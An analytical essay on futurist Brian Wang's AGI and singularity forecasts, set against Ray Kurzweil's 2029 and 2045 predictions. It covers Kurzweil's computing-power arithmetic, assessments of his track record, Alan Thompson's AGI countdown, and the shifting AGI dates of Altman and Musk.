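# Brian Wang's AGI forecasts and his treatment of Ray Kurzweil's singularity predictions

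## Brian Wang, his blog and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Brian Wang is a futurist who writes NextBigFuture, a blog on emerging technology that covers AI, robotics, space, medicine, anti-aging research and nanotechnology. Wang has a computer science degree and an MBA from Canadian universities, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, and worked in information technology for 20 years, part of that time running his own consulting company. He has belonged to nanotechnology groups since 1994. He claims in the author note under his posts that the blog has a million readers a month and ranks first among science news blogs.

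Much of Wang's writing on the future of AI uses two of Ray Kurzweil's predicted dates as reference points. Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early reading machines for blind people and later worked at Google, has predicted since 1999 that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. In 2005 he predicted that what he calls the Singularity would occur in 2045.

Kurzweil's 2029 date is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. How demanding that definition is depends on which human is meant, and Kurzweil's version is very demanding. In an October 2024 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, transcribed in Alan Thompson's *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said he means a machine that equals or beats any human at anything humans do. This is close to what most writers call superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than the best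 humans in practically every field, though some forecasters reserve the term for AI that outdoes all humans combined.

Kurzweil uses the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, as his marker for human-level AI. Judges hold typed conversations with people and with a machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which one is the machine. Kurzweil gives the same year for AI passing this test and for AI outdoing every person at everything, although these are rather different achievements.

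A technological singularity is a period of change so fast that nobody living before it can foresee life after it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traced the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, to I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, and to the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil borrows the word from physics and mathematics as a metaphor. He expects growth to become too fast for unaided humans to follow, but not infinite.

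### How Kurzweil gets to 2029

The forecast starts from a graph in the 2001 essay, where Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 had bought across 49 machines of the twentieth century. He found that the amount doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He explains this by the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that progress compounds because engineers use each generation of a technology to build the next. As the technology gets cheaper, people also put more money into it, which increases the growth rate. When one technique reaches its limit, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, another takes over.

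To turn the graph into a date, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) put it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) for a machine that does what a brain does, and 10¹⁹ cps for one that copies the detailed behaviour of every neuron. He projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. That is ten times the lower estimate, so $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one brain a few years earlier, in the late 2020s.

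He gave a looser version of the same reasoning in an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), saying he had needed "about a trillion calculations per second" to match humans and that the graph reached this in 2029. A trillion is 10¹², ten thousand times less than the 2005 figure. He most likely meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his graph, in which case $10,000 would buy enough computing power to match a human brain.

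Fast hardware needs the right program, and Kurzweil expected to get that program by copying the brain. In 2005 he could cite a few working models of brain regions. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated part of the cerebellum, the region that coordinates movement, with more than 10,000 artificial neurons and 300,000 connections. They paired a tone with a puff of air to the eye, as in a standard conditioning experiment, and the simulation learned and unlearned the association much as people and animals do. Lloyd Watts had built a model of the auditory system that could pick one speaker out of background noise.

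These were tiny pieces of the brain, which has about a hundred trillion connections. The Texas model had roughly three for every billion of those. But annual doubling would close that gap in about 28 years, and Kurzweil thought brain scanning and modelling were doubling about that fast. In a talk Big Think published as *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said the reverse engineering of the human brain would be complete by 2029.

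Kurzweil has money on the date. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a bet, administered by the Long Now Foundation, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and the winner chooses a charity to receive it. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out in full, are much stricter than a short chat with a bot. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer has to clear two hurdles:

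1. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
2. When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three real people.

The human contestants must be unenhanced by the standards of 2001, and everyone may lie about their life history. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which stays open until the end of 2029.

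### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil derived the 2045 date in about a page of his 2005 book, using only multiplication. He began with his estimate that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. The world was spending about $100 billion a year on computation, and he assumed that this would rise to $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's purchases would add 10²⁶ cps. He also got 10²⁶ cps for all human brains combined, by multiplying 10¹⁶ cps per brain by a population rounded up to 10¹⁰. He then looked ahead to the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps.

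| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computation each year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| New computation relative to all brains | about equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps per $1,000, which includes specialised chips and idle computers used over the internet. That would make the yearly total 10²⁹ cps, already a thousand times the capacity of all human brains by his preferred estimate.

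AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI progress, reviewed the same pages in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Its reconstruction has the same inputs and billionfold result, except that it mistakenly puts the last step in the 1940s. The group did find gaps in Kurzweil's reasoning. He compares the computing power that people *add* in a year with the capacity of all human brains, when he should use total computing power. AI Impacts thinks this makes little difference if computers last only a few years, which seems right.

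The jump from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps looks like a bigger problem, and AI Impacts does not raise it. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings. For these to fit between 2032 and 2045, computing per dollar has to double about every five months, more than twice as fast as the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001. He projected this in 2005 because he expected the doublings to keep speeding up. In the Big Think talk, he expected a millionfold gain in 20 years and a billionfold gain in 25, so the last thousandfold gain would take only five years.

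Kurzweil's own later figures do not show that acceleration. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is one doubling every 16 months. He now describes the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means steady exponential growth without the extra acceleration he saw in 2001. At that rate, 30 doublings take 40 years and end in the 2070s. Starting from the more generous 10²⁰ cps brings the end forward only to around 2060.

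Kurzweil's nearer figure is closer to the current trend. He told Science Friday that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second (cps), and at the recent pace $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps around 2036, a few years later than he predicted. Heavier spending on chips and better software, which Kurzweil counts as a multiplier on top of the hardware, could each make up part of the longer delay in the later figure. But with updated inputs, the 2005 calculation no longer gives 2045.

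### Why the early 2030s do not count

Kurzweil projected that machines would add the equivalent of all living human brains each year from the early 2030s, but he dated the singularity to 2045. He explained in 2005 that the earlier level would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence", whereas a billion times as much would be. AI Impacts found the distinction unclear and suggested that a billionfold might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. The threshold is a judgement, and if Kurzweil had chosen a thousandfold instead, the same projection would have put the singularity in the second half of the 2030s.

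Diamandis asked Kurzweil much the same question in the October 2024 interview: why would the singularity come so late if human-level AI arrives in 2029 and several doublings follow? This time Kurzweil answered that AI will go beyond what humans can do in the 2030s, and will seem remarkable, but the singularity comes when humans merge with the AI and can do everything it does themselves. He expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through the capillaries during the 2030s and connect it to computers in the cloud. He thinks that by 2045 the combined intelligence will be so large that nobody today can describe what having it will be like. Diamandis also asked whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden takeoff. Kurzweil said it would not and that growth would stay exponential.

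People who repeat Kurzweil's 2045 date tend to leave out the merger of humans with AI that he predicts for that year. In the Metatrends newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, from early 2026, Diamandis described 2045 as the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins to improve itself. Kurzweil expects superintelligent machines earlier, in the 2030s. Comparing a laboratory chief's date for superintelligence with Kurzweil's 2045 therefore doesn't show that Kurzweil is more cautious, because the dates refer to different events.

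### Hardware without software

The main objection to both dates is that people could have cheap computation and still not know how to build a mind. Kurzweil accepts this. He wrote in 2005 that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence matters even more. But he argued that the software would come from studying the brain, and that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. He said that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling in size about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data.

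Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding grows this way. AI Impacts regarded this as the central disagreement and added that Kurzweil never translated his claim into a number of years. He argued that brain science was moving fast but did not show that it would finish by 2029, when the hardware would be ready.

Wang once made the same assumption about the brain but reached a different timetable. In an early article that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, he expected a nanofactory, a machine that builds products with molecular precision, within five to fifteen years, and considered its effects from 2011 to 2025. He expected human-level AI to come later because engineers would probably need nanofactory technology to reverse engineer the brain.

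The language models that write code and pass bar exams learned from enormous amounts of text, and their developers needed neither a nanofactory nor a finished map of the brain. Kurzweil's 2024 book credits new algorithms and "big data" for the breakthroughs. His 2029 forecast may prove right even though half of his reasoning for it was wrong. Sceptics had good reason to doubt his argument about software, but a much cruder method worked once there was enough computation, and he had used his hardware curve to predict roughly when that would be.

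### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil has kept both dates. In the June 2024 interview with Science Friday, he saw no reason to change 2029, though he thought human-level AI would "probably" come sooner. He mentioned that Elon Musk expected it within two years. He said of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction."

Kurzweil now predicts a smaller change by 2045 than he once did. In 2017 he said humans would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, in remarks preserved in The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (2017). Since 2024 he has said a millionfold. That thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or about 13 years at the recent pace of computing, but he has kept the same date.

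Thompson's *Ray Kurzweil* also transcribes a talk Kurzweil gave at a technology conference in Barcelona in March 2025, in which he said that AGI would be here by 2029 and called 2045 "a conservative estimate". MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reported on a lecture he gave that October at his old university, where he said that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will expand a millionfold. He was still defending the merger in November 2026, when Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed his view that AI is something humans made, "a way of us expanding who we are", but he gave no dates there.

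## How Wang read the singularity predictions before ChatGPT

In March 2006, a nanotechnology newsletter by Rawstern, Wang and Varga published Wang's list *Predictions For A Technological Future*, which gives ranges of years for well over a hundred developments. Wang expected AI to pass the Turing test between 2012 and 2017, at least 12 years before Kurzweil's date of 2029. He expected what he called "Singularity AI", with a billion times human intelligence, between 2035 and 2050, roughly when Kurzweil expected the singularity.

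The notes Wang printed with the list do not explain either date, but he also expected a 10-petaflop computer in 2012 or 2013. Ten petaflops is 10¹⁶ operations per second, which matches Kurzweil's lower estimate for a human brain, so Wang's range for the Turing test begins in the year when he thought one machine might have enough hardware to match a person. If that was his reasoning, the hardware was not enough. Japan's K computer passed 10 petaflops in late 2011, slightly ahead of his schedule, but by the end of 2017 no machine could have won Kurzweil his bet with Kapor.

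Wang filed Singularity AI under molecular nanotechnology rather than computing. This fits his early view that engineers would probably need nanofactories to reverse engineer the brain. He expected the first simple nanofactory between 2015 and 2023.

His dates were also early compared with other people's. He expected AI to be a billion times past human-level intelligence by 2050. In an informal online poll that the futurist Bruce Klein ran in 2007, about half of the 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*.

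### The mundane singularity

In posts from June and October 2008, Wang described a "mundane singularity", in which people could get much of the singularity's promised benefit without superhuman AI or molecular nanotechnology. He still thought superhuman AI was achievable. Because the mundane singularity does not depend on superhuman AI, it avoids an objection that IEEE Spectrum reported in 2010 from neuroscientists and AI researchers, who said nobody knew how to build such AI.

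Wang's plan was ambitious, though its methods were mundane. He set nine goals, and one of his measurable targets was a yearly income of $250,000 per person. American output per person was about $48,000 in 2008, and the world average was under $10,000. To reach the target within the 20-year horizon of a later version of the plan, output per person would have to grow by more than 8% a year in the United States and more than 17% a year worldwide. Wang had pointed out in 2006 that China's economy grew by 6 to 12% a year for 30 years, but China started poor and could copy technology that richer countries already had.

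Wang kept revising the plan. His post *Progress to the Mundane Singularity by Dec 2016* (2011) starts from a list of 17 technologies and policies and adds an eighteenth item on memristors (components that HP hoped would replace existing memory chips) and other improvements in computing. The 18-item version therefore dates from October 2011 or later. Companies or governments were already working on most of the entries, such as mass-produced nuclear reactors, factory-built skyscrapers, faster broadband and cheaper spaceflight. Wang labelled one entry "not so mundane", the one on quantum computers, photonics and neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons. He gives AI a single line, as a way to speed up innovation.

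The entry on public health shows the appeal of the approach, since none of the measures it describes needs a new invention. Wang wrote that cleaner stoves in poor countries could save about 1.6 million lives a year, and that clean water and universal vaccination could each save millions more. He then claimed that people could avoid or postpone about 37 million of the world's 55 million yearly deaths, but these three measures seem unlikely to get anywhere near that number.

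The 2011 post gave many of its entries a deadline of December 2016. Wang thought SpaceX might have flown back the first stage of a rocket by then, and it landed one in December 2015. He also correctly expected that nobody would have commercialised fully robotic cars in any meaningful way. He expected SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket to be flying regularly by 2016, but it didn't fly until 2018. He expected China's first commercial-scale pebble-bed reactor by about 2015, but it didn't connect to the grid until 2021.

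Some predictions on the list did not come true. Wang relayed HP's statement at a conference that it would have a memristor chip on the market within 18 months, but HP never sold one. He named four companies that "could" develop a full-scale commercial fusion prototype by the deadline, and none of them did. He also repeated an earlier prediction of 50 million robots by the end of 2016 and a billion by 2020, but the world had far fewer than a billion in 2020.

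Wang recognized that a technology can exist before it is widely used, but he underestimated how long adoption would take. He wrote in 2011 that the mundane singularity would have "a normal adoption and deployment cycle", with its effects building up through the 2020s. In the notes to his 2006 list, he was confident that the technology for fast internet connections would be ready, but less sure about the business climate, because companies had lost billions on broadband during the dot-com years.

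### Ten years either side of Kurzweil's dates

Wang returned to Kurzweil's predictions in a spring 2022 post, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He added a margin of ten years on each side of Kurzweil's dates rather than making a new forecast. This gives 2019 to 2039 for the Turing test and 2035 to 2055 for the singularity. The singularity range is close to the one Wang gave for Singularity AI in 2006. The Turing test range begins two years after his earlier one ended.

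In the same post, Wang checked a set of technology predictions that Peter Diamandis had gathered in 2018 against what had happened since. He thought large changes depend on businesses scaling up and on regulation, much as he had argued about the mundane singularity. This is a better reason to expect a delay in Kurzweil's 2045 date than in his date for the Turing test. A laboratory can build a machine that passes the test without selling it or asking a regulator, but putting molecule-sized robots into people's brains, as Kurzweil expects before 2045, would depend heavily on businesses scaling up and on regulators' approval.

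Kurzweil allowed himself less leeway on dates than Wang allowed him. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, makes predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) argued that he had specified these by decade, not by year, and he counted some as "essentially correct" because they were only a few years from coming true. He did not extend this leeway to ten years. In an earlier tally, printed in IEEE Spectrum, he listed two predictions as "10 years off", separately from those he had got right. His argument about decades does not apply to 2045, which comes from his 2005 book, and his bet with Kapor has a fixed deadline of the end of 2029.

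It is hard to be wrong with a 20-year range. Three years of the first range had already passed when Wang wrote, so it could only be wrong if no machine passed the test by the end of 2039. The second range would be wrong if the singularity came either before or after it, but people would have to wait until 2055 to know that the singularity had not come in time.

The two ranges also overlap between 2035 and 2039. Kurzweil puts 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, which gives people time to merge with the machines. With Wang's margins, the singularity could come as late as 36 years after human-level AI or as early as four years before it.

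Whether the singularity could arrive before Wang's range begins depends on how it is defined. His paraphrase of the 2045 prediction leaves out the merger of humans with AI. *What does being on track for the predicted technological singularity mean*, which checks progress towards Kurzweil's date, also leaves out the merger. It defines the singularity as AI overtaking humans as the smartest and most capable life form. Its main test is whether there is a lot of computing power and very powerful AI, and it predicts that the computing power will arrive between 2041 and 2059.

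If the singularity just means that machines have overtaken people, superintelligent AI built in 2032 would bring it about three years before Wang's range begins. This would not contradict Kurzweil's prediction, because his version involves humans merging with machines, which would still be to come.

### How often Kurzweil has been right

A ten-year margin would be reasonable if most of Kurzweil's predictions came true within ten years of their dates. Several people have graded his predictions, with very different results.

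In the 2010 essay, Kurzweil himself rated 86% of the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Earlier that year, he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them (94%) in the top two categories.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted this as true because music players, cameras and phones are portable computers too. He also counted as true his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, while citing analysts who expected one major type of 3D chip to have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, complained in IEEE Spectrum that most of the predictions had so many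 loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His main example was Kurzweil's 2005 statement that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie argued that if this only meant small devices would do more of the work, it was already true in 2005, when people were carrying BlackBerrys.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong did not trust the ratings he could find, so he organised a new assessment, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the claims about 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people took part, and one of them marked all 172. They rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. Giving each assessor equal weight, however many predictions they had marked, barely changed the results. A second group of volunteers, on a site called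 Youtopia, rated the predictions more harshly.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions about 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers marked up to 105 statements each and produced 3,078 judgements. The results were much worse, and about half of the judgements were an outright "false". A reader derived the table's percentages for 2019 from the published graph.

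| Who graded | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The software engineer Dan Luu arrived at a much lower number still, 7%, in a 2022 comparison of well-known futurists. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

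Part of the disagreement comes from how people divide up the text. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives the prediction a score of 50% even though it was wrong about intelligent roads, its only interesting claim. Easy predictions can also raise a score, such as the volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019, that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue.

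Splitting can also count against Kurzweil, because one wrong assumption may make several predictions false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the predictions for 2019, and they marked all of them false. These five were about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

Armstrong thought the 2009 results were pretty good for ten-year predictions, and that most people's guesses in 1999 about 2019 would have been a lot worse than Kurzweil's. This seems fair, since many of the claims were specific enough that a random guess would almost always miss. But none of the volunteer results comes close to 86%, and Kurzweil is clearly a bad judge of his own accuracy.

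For Wang's margin, the size of the delays matters more than the percentage. Some readers of the 2019 assessment suspected that Kurzweil gets the facts right but is a decade too early. If so, ten years is about the right allowance, and the Turing test falls at the end of Wang's range. Another reader thought it more likely that Kurzweil expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. His 30-year forecast from 1999 would then come true in 2059 and his 40-year forecast from 2005 in 2085, both far outside Wang's ranges. That reader put only 25% on this pattern and 15% on a constant ten-year delay. Under either pattern, events happen later than Kurzweil predicted, and a margin that is equal on both sides does not reflect that.

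The overall score may be too pessimistic a guide to 2029, though, because Kurzweil did better on some subjects than on others. A reader who reviewed the 2019 predictions in 2020 thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but had generally done much better on software. Kurzweil had expected computers made of carbon nanotubes, but silicon was still standard. He had correctly predicted speech recognition, translation apps for ordinary conversation and the wide use of neural networks. Several of these arrived only in the last few years before the deadline, and the reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them just by extrapolating from the language software of the time.

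## Forecasts Wang relayed and dates he gave after GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Wang's writing that year about how close AI was to human level mostly relayed other people's views.

One of them was Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, who argued that GPT-4 was intelligent. He and his colleagues had tried an early version on problems it was unlikely to have memorised, such as writing code that draws a unicorn and working out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They judged it against a definition of intelligence that psychologists had signed in the 1990s and found that it could reason, solve problems and handle abstract ideas, but planned badly and did not keep learning from experience. They called it an early, incomplete AGI and gave no date for a complete one.

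Wang relayed a forecast from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI. Goertzel expected human-level AI in three to eight years, or between 2026 and 2031 counting from 2023. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls within that range.

Wang also relayed a running score from Alan Thompson, the writer who transcribed Kurzweil's 2024 interview. In *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson (2020–2026) estimates progress toward AGI as a percentage. He mainly defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the median human, a much lower standard than Kurzweil's, but he also wants it to have a body. It should be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture.

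### How 56% became a date

Thompson's score stood at 56% when Wang wrote about it, so the post dates from between October and December 2023. Wang relayed two extrapolations that followers of the score had made that summer. An exponential curve reached 100% in July 2025, and a polynomial curve reached it in October 2026.

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor every year, so it climbs faster the higher it gets. A polynomial is a sum of powers of time, the simplest case being a straight line, and this one climbed more slowly. Thompson had the score at 39% in October 2022 and 56% a year later. A straight line that passes exactly through both readings gains 17 points a year and reaches 100% about 2.6 years after the second, while an exponential that also fits both exactly grows by a factor of about 1.44 a year and takes 1.6 years.

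The starting point matters just as much. Thompson put GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, at 30%, and a curve that starts there is flatter.

| Readings used | Straight line reaches 100% | Exponential reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 (39%) and October 2023 (56%) | May 2026 | May 2025 |
| November 2020 (30%) and October 2023 (56%) | September 2028 | June 2026 |

These dates are more than three years apart, and nothing in the readings tells a forecaster which one to believe.

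The exponential forecast of 18 July 2025 was wrong, as Thompson had the score at 94% on that day. An updated version from December 2023 used six more months of readings but was further off, giving 26 January 2025, when the score was 88%. The score had jumped from 56% to 64% shortly before the update, and the curve extrapolated from that jump.

The polynomial forecast did much better. Thompson raised the score to 99% in October 2026, the month the curve reached 100%, and the score was still 99% when he updated the page on 11 November. But this was partly luck. A straight line from July 2023 to October 2026 would have passed through about 70% in October 2024, when the real score was already 83%. The score rose 27 points in the year to October 2024, 12 in the next year and 4 in the year after that. Neither of the curves Wang relayed slows like this as it approaches 100%.

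A more basic problem is that Thompson decides how many points each development is worth rather than measuring progress, so fitting a curve to the scores extrapolates his opinions. In March 2023 he wrote that the countdown needed physical embodiment to reach 60%, but that December he moved it past 60% for Gemini Ultra, a Google model without a body, which had scored 90% on a test of academic knowledge.

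In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that leaves out physical skills but sets the bar at a well-educated person rather than an average one. They put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 58%, well below Thompson's figures of 48% for GPT-4 and 88% for a model he considered comparable to GPT-5. Thompson accused them of moving the goalposts.

Thompson is still waiting mostly for physical abilities. By September 2026 he knew of no public text-only benchmark on which average people reliably beat the best models, but in July a new Google DeepMind robot model had screwed in a light bulb on only 36% of attempts. Thompson also wants AI that keeps learning after training. Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, declared in March 2026 that it had arrived, when Thompson's score was 97%.

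### Wang's own dates in July 2024

Wang gave his own dates in a July 2024 post criticising the AI commentator David Shapiro, who had predicted AGI by that September. Wang expected "technical" AGI in about 2025 and "real deal" AGI between late 2025 and the end of 2026, with delays of one to three years possible. He expected superintelligence by 2027.

Wang criticised Shapiro's forecast as too early, but his own date for technical AGI was only about a year later. The names suggest that technical AGI would meet some formal definition and that real-deal AGI would do what people hope for, but neither date means much unless the reader knows which definition and which tasks are meant.

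The three-year allowance for delay is large enough to move Wang's AGI forecast from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, the same as Kurzweil's. If only AGI slipped that far, it would arrive two years after the superintelligence Wang forecast by 2027, so a delay to AGI would presumably push both dates back.

### The ladder of February 2025

By early 2025 Wang thought the singularity had started. *Now is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* (Wang, 2025) builds on *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a popular essay that Wang had read as a guide to how the singularity would unfold. He pictured the singularity as a series of growth rates, each steeper than the last, and argued from the growth of computing power that the steep part had begun. This is a third meaning of the word, alongside Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines and AI overtaking people, and a singularity in this sense can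 begin before anyone has built AGI.

He then set out a ladder of dates:

| Year | What Wang expected |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Debatable AGI |
| 2026 | Clear AGI and debatable superintelligence |
| 2027 | Clear superintelligence |

Wang took his definitions of AGI and superintelligence from Urban's essay. An AGI is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, far outdoes the best human brains, even in scientific creativity and social skills. These definitions are stricter than those of Thompson, who counts a machine as superintelligent once it performs like a human expert in practically any field.

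"Debatable" and "clear" are problematic terms because they describe how much people would argue about a machine, and Wang gave no test for when such an argument is settled.

Debatable AGI is a very low bar, because people were already debating whether AI had reached AGI years before Wang made the forecast. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, called GPT-3 AGI in 2020, and Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote in October 2023 that AGI was "already here". Wang said debatable AGI would be Grok 4, the next model from Elon Musk's company xAI, together with Grok's video and voice features. For the second half of 2025 he also expected unsupervised driverless taxis and about 10,000 Tesla robots doing useful factory work. Those predictions are easy to check, but none of them is part of his definition of AGI, which covers only intellectual tasks.

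Clear AGI is harder to judge, because people may raise their standard for it as machines improve. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked in October 2023 that his company defined AGI as "the thing we don't have quite yet". He thought that ten years earlier, many people would have accepted something like GPT-4 or GPT-5 as AGI. If he is right, a machine could meet Wang's definition in 2026 and people could still disagree about whether it was AGI.

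Wang wrote that from 2027 nobody could reasonably dispute that clear superintelligence had arrived, and that people would see anyone who still did in 2028 or 2029 as "just in denial". This makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute by pointing to disagreement, since he dismisses in advance anyone who disagrees. A better test would use Bostrom's definition and compare the machine with the best humans in selected fields.

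The years for these stages are almost the same as in July 2024, if "debatable AGI" means "technical AGI" and "clear AGI" means "the real deal". The main change is that Wang had become more confident and no longer mentioned a delay of one to three years.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Wang's June 2025 post on the "gentle singularity" relays Altman's newly published essay of that name. It opens with the claim that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". Wang had made a similar announcement four months earlier, but with different forecasts. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) gave no year for AGI or superintelligence, and said only that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He thought systems that can work out new insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Wang expected thousands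 of working robots in 2025 and clear superintelligence by 2027.

Altman also expected ordinary life to change slowly, writing that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Anyone who counts his essay as support for Wang's ladder is relying more on the word "singularity" than on what Altman predicted.

Altman uses the word "singularity" loosely. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*), although eighteen months earlier he had said it was already past the event horizon. He also said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would go well for people. He thought it would need limits on how fast and how far it goes. If governments impose such limits, the later steps of a ladder like Wang's could take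 longer than the technology alone requires.

### Musk's moving date

In January 2026 Wang published a post that dates AGI to 2026 or 2027 and superintelligence to about 2030. The post appears to summarise Musk's predictions, though it reads like a new forecast by Wang. That month, Fortune reported, Musk said on Peter Diamandis's podcast that AGI would arrive in 2026, that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and that AI was improving tenfold every year. If the dates were Wang's own, he would have moved his date for superintelligence back by about three years in less than a year.

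The two dates for superintelligence also use different definitions, since Musk's standard of all humans combined is far higher than Bostrom's. Wang could expect clear superintelligence in 2027 and also agree with Musk about 2030.

Musk's numbers are consistent only with an extra assumption. If AI equals one person in 2026 and improves tenfold a year, it will equal 10,000 people by 2030 and eight billion by about 2036. To equal eight billion by 2030, it would have to start as the equivalent of about 800,000 people. That isn't absurd, because a company can run many copies of one model at once, but much of the total would then come from the number of copies. It is also doubtful that intelligence adds up this way.

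Musk has changed his date for AGI several times:

| When Musk spoke | When he expected AGI |
|---|---|
| Around the start of June 2022 | By 2029 |
| May 2024 | 2025 |
| December 2025 | Perhaps as soon as 2026 |
| January 2026 | 2026 |

The 2022 date was controversial because people thought it too early. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered him a bet on it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, had put up $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts brought the pool to half a million. To count as AGI, a system would have to do at least three of five things:

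1. Watch a film and accurately explain the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
3. Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk had not responded when they wrote. The list would let two people who disagree about AGI find out who was right, which the words "debatable" and "clear" do not.

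Two years later, in May 2024, Musk brought the date forward by four years. Asked how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In September 2025 he wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5 and that he had "never thought that before", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025). This doesn't strictly contradict his earlier answer, since he could have expected another company to reach AGI first. By December he was telling xAI's staff that they might reach it in 2026.

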